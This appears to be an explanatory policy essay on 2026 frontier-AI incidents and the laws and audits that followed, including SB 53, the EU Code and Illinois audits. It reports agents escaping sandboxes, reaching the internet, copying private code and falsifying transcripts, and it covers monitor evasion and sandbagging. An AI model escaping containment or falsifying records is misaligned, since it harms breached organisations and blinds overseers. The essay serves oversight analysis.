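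OpenAI has also used teams of its strongest models to attack its new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, reports that the models found ways to escape the hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for these gaps and publishing the results. Under the British nuclear regulator's rule, though, a significant number of faults found at this stage would count as evidence against the process that produced the system.

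The published evidence that the new controls work appears to come from OpenAI itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations of AI incidents that would also examine whether a developer's countermeasures reliably address the causes. Anthropic announced in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, and a month later it was still planning one.

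### Configuration errors or unreliable barriers?

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's agents, which found a way through a barrier, with models that used connections somebody had left open. Anthropic makes the same distinction and describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of how its models reached the internet, since routine checking would have found the connection however capable the models were.

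Better routine work would also have limited the damage at OpenAI. Staff could have asked in May why supposedly isolated agents were online, or stopped the tests in June. But an ordinary configuration check would not have found previously unknown flaws in the server software. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and still lost control of its agents, so tested barriers can fail too. A test shows at most that a barrier held against the people or models that attacked it, for as long as they kept trying. If the next model is better at finding flaws, the earlier result is weak evidence that the barrier will hold.

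Developers therefore need both kinds of check. Before every run, someone should confirm from inside the sandbox that it has no outside connection. Whenever developers have a more capable model, they should use it to attack the barrier again. Removing the internet connection makes both jobs easier because fewer routes remain to check. AECL made a similar change after the Therac-25 accidents by adding hardware interlocks, so that safety no longer depended on software alone.

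OpenAI now says that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. A monitor can make up for an imperfect sandbox, but the combination is much weaker if a single cause can defeat both. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands. An agent that can escape its sandbox might also be able to falsify the records that a monitor reads.

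## Frontier AI laws and outside audits: what evidence developers must now give

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to publish about the agents that left their test environments in 2026. California and the European Union now require developers to publish or hand over some of their safety evidence, and New York and Illinois will do so from 2027. All of these rules require developers to explain how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, but none sets a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be.

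| Rules | Evidence required | Who sees it | Who checks it | Who sets the acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report with each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | The public sees the framework and model reports; a state office sees the rest | Nobody has to before release, but the state can sue | The developer |
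| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | A framework, and a full risk assessment before release | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office | The developer, which must justify its choice |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports | The public and a new state office | The state office, and the state can sue | The developer |
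| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The public and state officials | An auditor that the developer hires | The developer |

### California holds companies to their own promises

SB 53 applies mainly to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much it involved outside evaluators. It can put these summaries in a system card.

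The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition sets a threshold for the severity of the harm but not for its probability. If one developer privately put the chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 a year and another put it at 1 in 100,000, both could publish the same description of how they assess and reduce the risk and still comply.

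SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities, so the developer sets the level of risk it is held to. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

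SB 53 gives published constraints legal force. It was not yet law when xAI exceeded its own limit on dishonest answers in August 2025, but a company that did the same today could face a fine. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to leave numbers out, because a promise to keep risks "acceptable" is much harder to break than a promise that a model will lie less than half the time. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

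A separate rule bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It also covers claims outside the framework, such as those in a blog post. If a developer announced that a fix had made a catastrophe 100,000 times less likely, as AECL did for the Therac-25's turntable, it would need reasonable grounds for the number.

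### Incidents the laws may not cover

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The narrow definition covers a theft of model weights or a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain deceptive behaviour by a model towards its developer.

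The break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of 2026, might not qualify. OpenAI's agents copied private code, but nobody reported injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The incident could still qualify as deception, but only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which might count, but a company could plausibly argue that it does not.

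In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI proposes a broader rule, under which developers would promptly notify any organisation whose security their models have breached during development or testing. This would be a useful addition, since the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its own incidents had noticed nothing.

### The EU asks for a justification

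The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though following it is not conclusive proof. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the Code's chapter on safety and security.

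According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to determining whether their model's risks are acceptable. They use that determination to decide whether to proceed. As in California, the developer sets the level of acceptable risk, but its framework must also contain "a description and justification" of the criteria. The developer must give an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

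An official who reads several companies' justifications can ask why one accepts a risk that another rejects. Over time, the answers could produce the common standard that the Code lacks. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, is less hopeful, because the Code lets companies decide how much to justify and what counts as an adequate justification.

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A developer can therefore comply by telling the AI Office that its models have a 50% chance of reaching a new tier by next summer. The Code also requires developers to estimate the risks from their models, but lets them decide how much risk is too much.

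### New York and Illinois

New York's law closely follows California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* still calls the required frameworks identical. The difference may matter later, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The maximum fine rises to $3 million for violations after the first.

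Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. This starting point makes it harder to delay a report by leaving an investigation unfinished. In July 2026 OpenAI found signs of a break-in on its own server about two weeks before it connected its agents with Hugging Face.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and most of the law takes effect in January 2027. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls. Carahsoft, a software supplier that has summarised the law for public agencies, says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to state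 officials.

Such an audit could reveal that a company skipped a test or ignored its own threshold, but it need not reveal whether the threshold was sensible. If a framework allowed the release of any model that lied less than half the time under pressure, an auditor who confirmed a score of 49% would have to report that the company had complied. A clean report would be evidence that the company followed its own process, but it would not establish an upper limit on how often the model fails.

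The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the California bill would also have required audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the provision. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that New York dropped a similar requirement.

### The White House accord and enforcement so far

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor might be embarrassed,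 but it would not face a fine under the accord.

There is little public record of enforcement under these laws. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains. But EU law protects the confidentiality of what companies send in, so outsiders may not learn what the Commission's AI Office has asked for or received. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. California's first anonymised report on incidents is due in 2027, and New York's in 2028.

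OpenAI defended its GPT-5.3-Codex release by saying that its framework was ambiguous, which shows one difficulty a prosecutor would face. To win a fine against a company for breaking its framework, California would have to prove what the framework meant, and the company could benefit from having written it unclearly.

### OpenAI's framework as an example of compliance

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological and similar weapons, and from loss of control, but it does not publish the probabilities.

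Instead, it describes in words three tiers for each of those risks. In cybersecurity, for example, a Tier 2 model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and Tier 3 closely follows the definition of Critical that OpenAI applied to Astra. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model has reached a new tier, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. But the final decision "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

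OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", allowing for "appropriate safety margins". It does not say what level is acceptable or how wide the margins are. An outsider could hardly show that OpenAI had broken this promise, because OpenAI could answer any criticism by saying that it considered the risk acceptable.

The promises that outsiders can check mostly concern paperwork, such as publishing important changes within 30 days. Even a technical statement in the security section is hard to refute: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." If an agent reached the internet through a server it had permission to use, OpenAI could still say that egress (connections out of the sandbox) was restricted, because it did not promise to block all such connections.

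The tiers for loss of control raise a similar problem, because OpenAI calls most of them exploratory and does not tie specific safeguards to them. A Tier 2 model can, among other things, reliably evade several detection methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. The monitor's poor results in OpenAI's sandbagging test are some evidence that Astra fits this part of the description, but a reader cannot tell what would follow if Astra were in Tier 2.

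The framework is still a reasonable attempt at compliance, since SB 53 requires OpenAI to describe its approach and the framework does so. Parts of that approach are cautious, such as treating a model as dangerous when tests cannot rule out the danger. OpenAI also keeps a more detailed Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Breaking a promise made only in that document might not violate the framework that SB 53 enforces, although a misleading statement about the promise could still be illegal.

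OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts under its framework, but does not commit to doing so for every model. The value of any outside check will depend on how much the evaluators can examine and disclose.

### Access to companies and their models

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. OpenAI also promised to expand outside access. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 a few days before Amodei's announcement without first giving Britain's AI Security Institute access. If evaluators' access depends on a developer's goodwill, the developer can withhold it for the model that most needs checking.

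Some experienced auditors doubt that documents and a desk are enough for an audit. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors most need to talk to people. METR's investigators had a similar problem at OpenAI, where they received more transcripts than they could read.

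Chiodo worries that evaluators who work beside a company's staff and go to its social events will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, a technology lawyer, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Boeing engineers who approved designs on the FAA's behalf faced a stronger conflict of interest because Boeing paid them. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so would reduce the risk of their growing too close to staff, but each would lose time learning a new system.

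A model may also behave differently for evaluators inside a company. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to be an AI company employee, models tended to be more cautious and reason longer, although the average effects were small. An evaluator using a staff account might therefore measure a slightly safer model than the public gets. Chiodo recommends sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. That would come closer to how the model is actually used, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that it cannot reveal new problems before they happen.

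### Who pays, and who may publish

Under Illinois' law, the developer chooses and hires its auditor. According to Carahsoft's summary, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, which would rule out owning its shares. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Even METR, which took no fee for its investigation at OpenAI, accepted free use of the company's models. New York does more to separate payment from control, because large developers must share the cost of the state office that oversees them but cannot replace it if they dislike its conclusions.

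Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic redact evaluators' reports to protect security, legal privilege and proprietary information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Some findings would help attackers, so Chiodo goes too far in saying that a company that reserves this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards makes the better objection that decisions about redaction will be political and commercial. A finding that a safeguard fails could be both unfavourable and sensitive, and the company would decide how to classify it. SB 53 at least requires companies to describe and justify redactions in their published documents, and to keep the redacted text for five years.

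There may not be enough qualified auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Illinois' auditors must also follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but Krywko reports that there is no agreement on what a rigorous audit of frontier AI involves. The delay until 2028 gives the field time to develop a standard. OpenAI has endorsed two California bills that could help: SB 813, on designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405, on the registration and independence of AI auditors.

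In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits of models before release would be effective. Almost all thought such audits were technically feasible. Illinois instead requires a yearly audit of compliance. OpenAI released Astra seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex, so a company could release a model and replace it between two yearly audits.

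### Whether companies act on findings

Even a well-run evaluation reduces risk only if someone acts on the results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and colleagues examined 449 reports on frontier models published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 179 findings of significant risk but could find no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%).

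Casper and colleagues counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a particular change and linked it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a weakness, perhaps to avoid drawing attackers' attention, would count as unresponsive. Companies may therefore have acted on some of the 86% of findings counted as having no response, and the remaining 14% is closer to a lower limit on how often they acted.

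If a company does not say what it changed, nobody outside can test whether the change worked. The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, much as ONR already expects for reactor software. The study documents some policy response by governments to 40 of 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether staff could work freely with outside evaluators. OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives both sides' accounts.

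Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. He said OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his statement that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the company had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

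OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had published. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a further statement that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

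The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations it alleges, and may have legitimate reasons not to discuss individual employees. The three researchers cannot easily disprove accusations they have not seen in detail. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dispute could make other employees more cautious with evaluators, because they do not know which conversations broke the rules. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect employees and help OpenAI show when someone had broken them.

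SB 53 offers limited protection to safety staff who talk to outside evaluators. It bars retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not among these recipients, and most conversations with them would concern ordinary technical matters rather than dangers or violations. Other California employment laws may still apply.

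### Numbers, safety cases or disclosure first

OpenAI now calls for stricter rules. Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks. He wants mandatory national requirements and "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", but does not propose a number for any of them.

One argument for numerical limits is that the company that profits from a release currently decides how much risk is acceptable, and the people exposed to the risk cannot see what it chose. If the law capped each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, ten developers at the cap would together have about a 1% chance per decade. Voters could debate whether 1% is too much, which they cannot do if the risk is described only as "material". A limit can also shape a design before anyone can prove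 that the design meets it, as the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's limit on claims for a single computer system does for British reactors.

The main objection to such a cap is that no feasible test could show whether a developer met it. Companies would submit guesses, as AECL did for the Therac-25. A regulator could avoid this by limiting something measurable. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, for example, Astra would have met a limit of 10 serious misbehaviour flags per 10,000 tasks, since its upper bound was about 9, while GPT-5.6 Sol would have exceeded it with about 13. But the limit would cover only misbehaviour that the monitor catches in that mix of tasks, and developers might train models to avoid being flagged. Meeting the limit would also provide little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened.

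Supporters of mandatory safety cases can argue that most of the relevant evidence is not a count of failures. A developer may rely on a model's inability to build a weapon, on filters that block requests and on monitors that catch what the filters miss. In a safety case, the developer must explain how these work together and why they are enough. The EU Code has led companies to do part of this. OpenAI, under its framework, documents why it considers each model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. A law could require an independent reviewer to approve this document before release, as British regulators already do for nuclear plants.

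A legal requirement would need reviewers with the time, expertise and authority to refuse approval if it is to prevent approvals like the one the Nimrod's independent adviser gave. These reviewers would come from the same small group of specialists that auditors need. The requirement would also rely on a method that nobody has shown to prevent accidents, although the same is true of most safety activities.

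The argument for requiring disclosure before setting limits is that legislators do not yet know enough to choose good ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It favours laws like SB 53, which let companies design their own safeguards but make them disclose evidence that the government can verify. Aviation followed a similar order, since officials based Concorde's safety target on the accident record of earlier airliners, but nobody has comparable figures for frontier AI.

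Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives developers' incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves are a reason to examine the paper's argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong. *Trust but Verify* also does not treat SB 53 as sufficient. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

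Disclosure will help governments set better limits only if they can calculate incident rates from the evidence. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, but not how many times they ran the model. California could learn that one company had three incidents and another had one, without learning that the first company had run its agents a hundred times as often. The US road safety regulator has the same problem with driverless cars, because it collects crash reports but not mileage. Legislators could require developers to report the number of runs without waiting for the science to mature.
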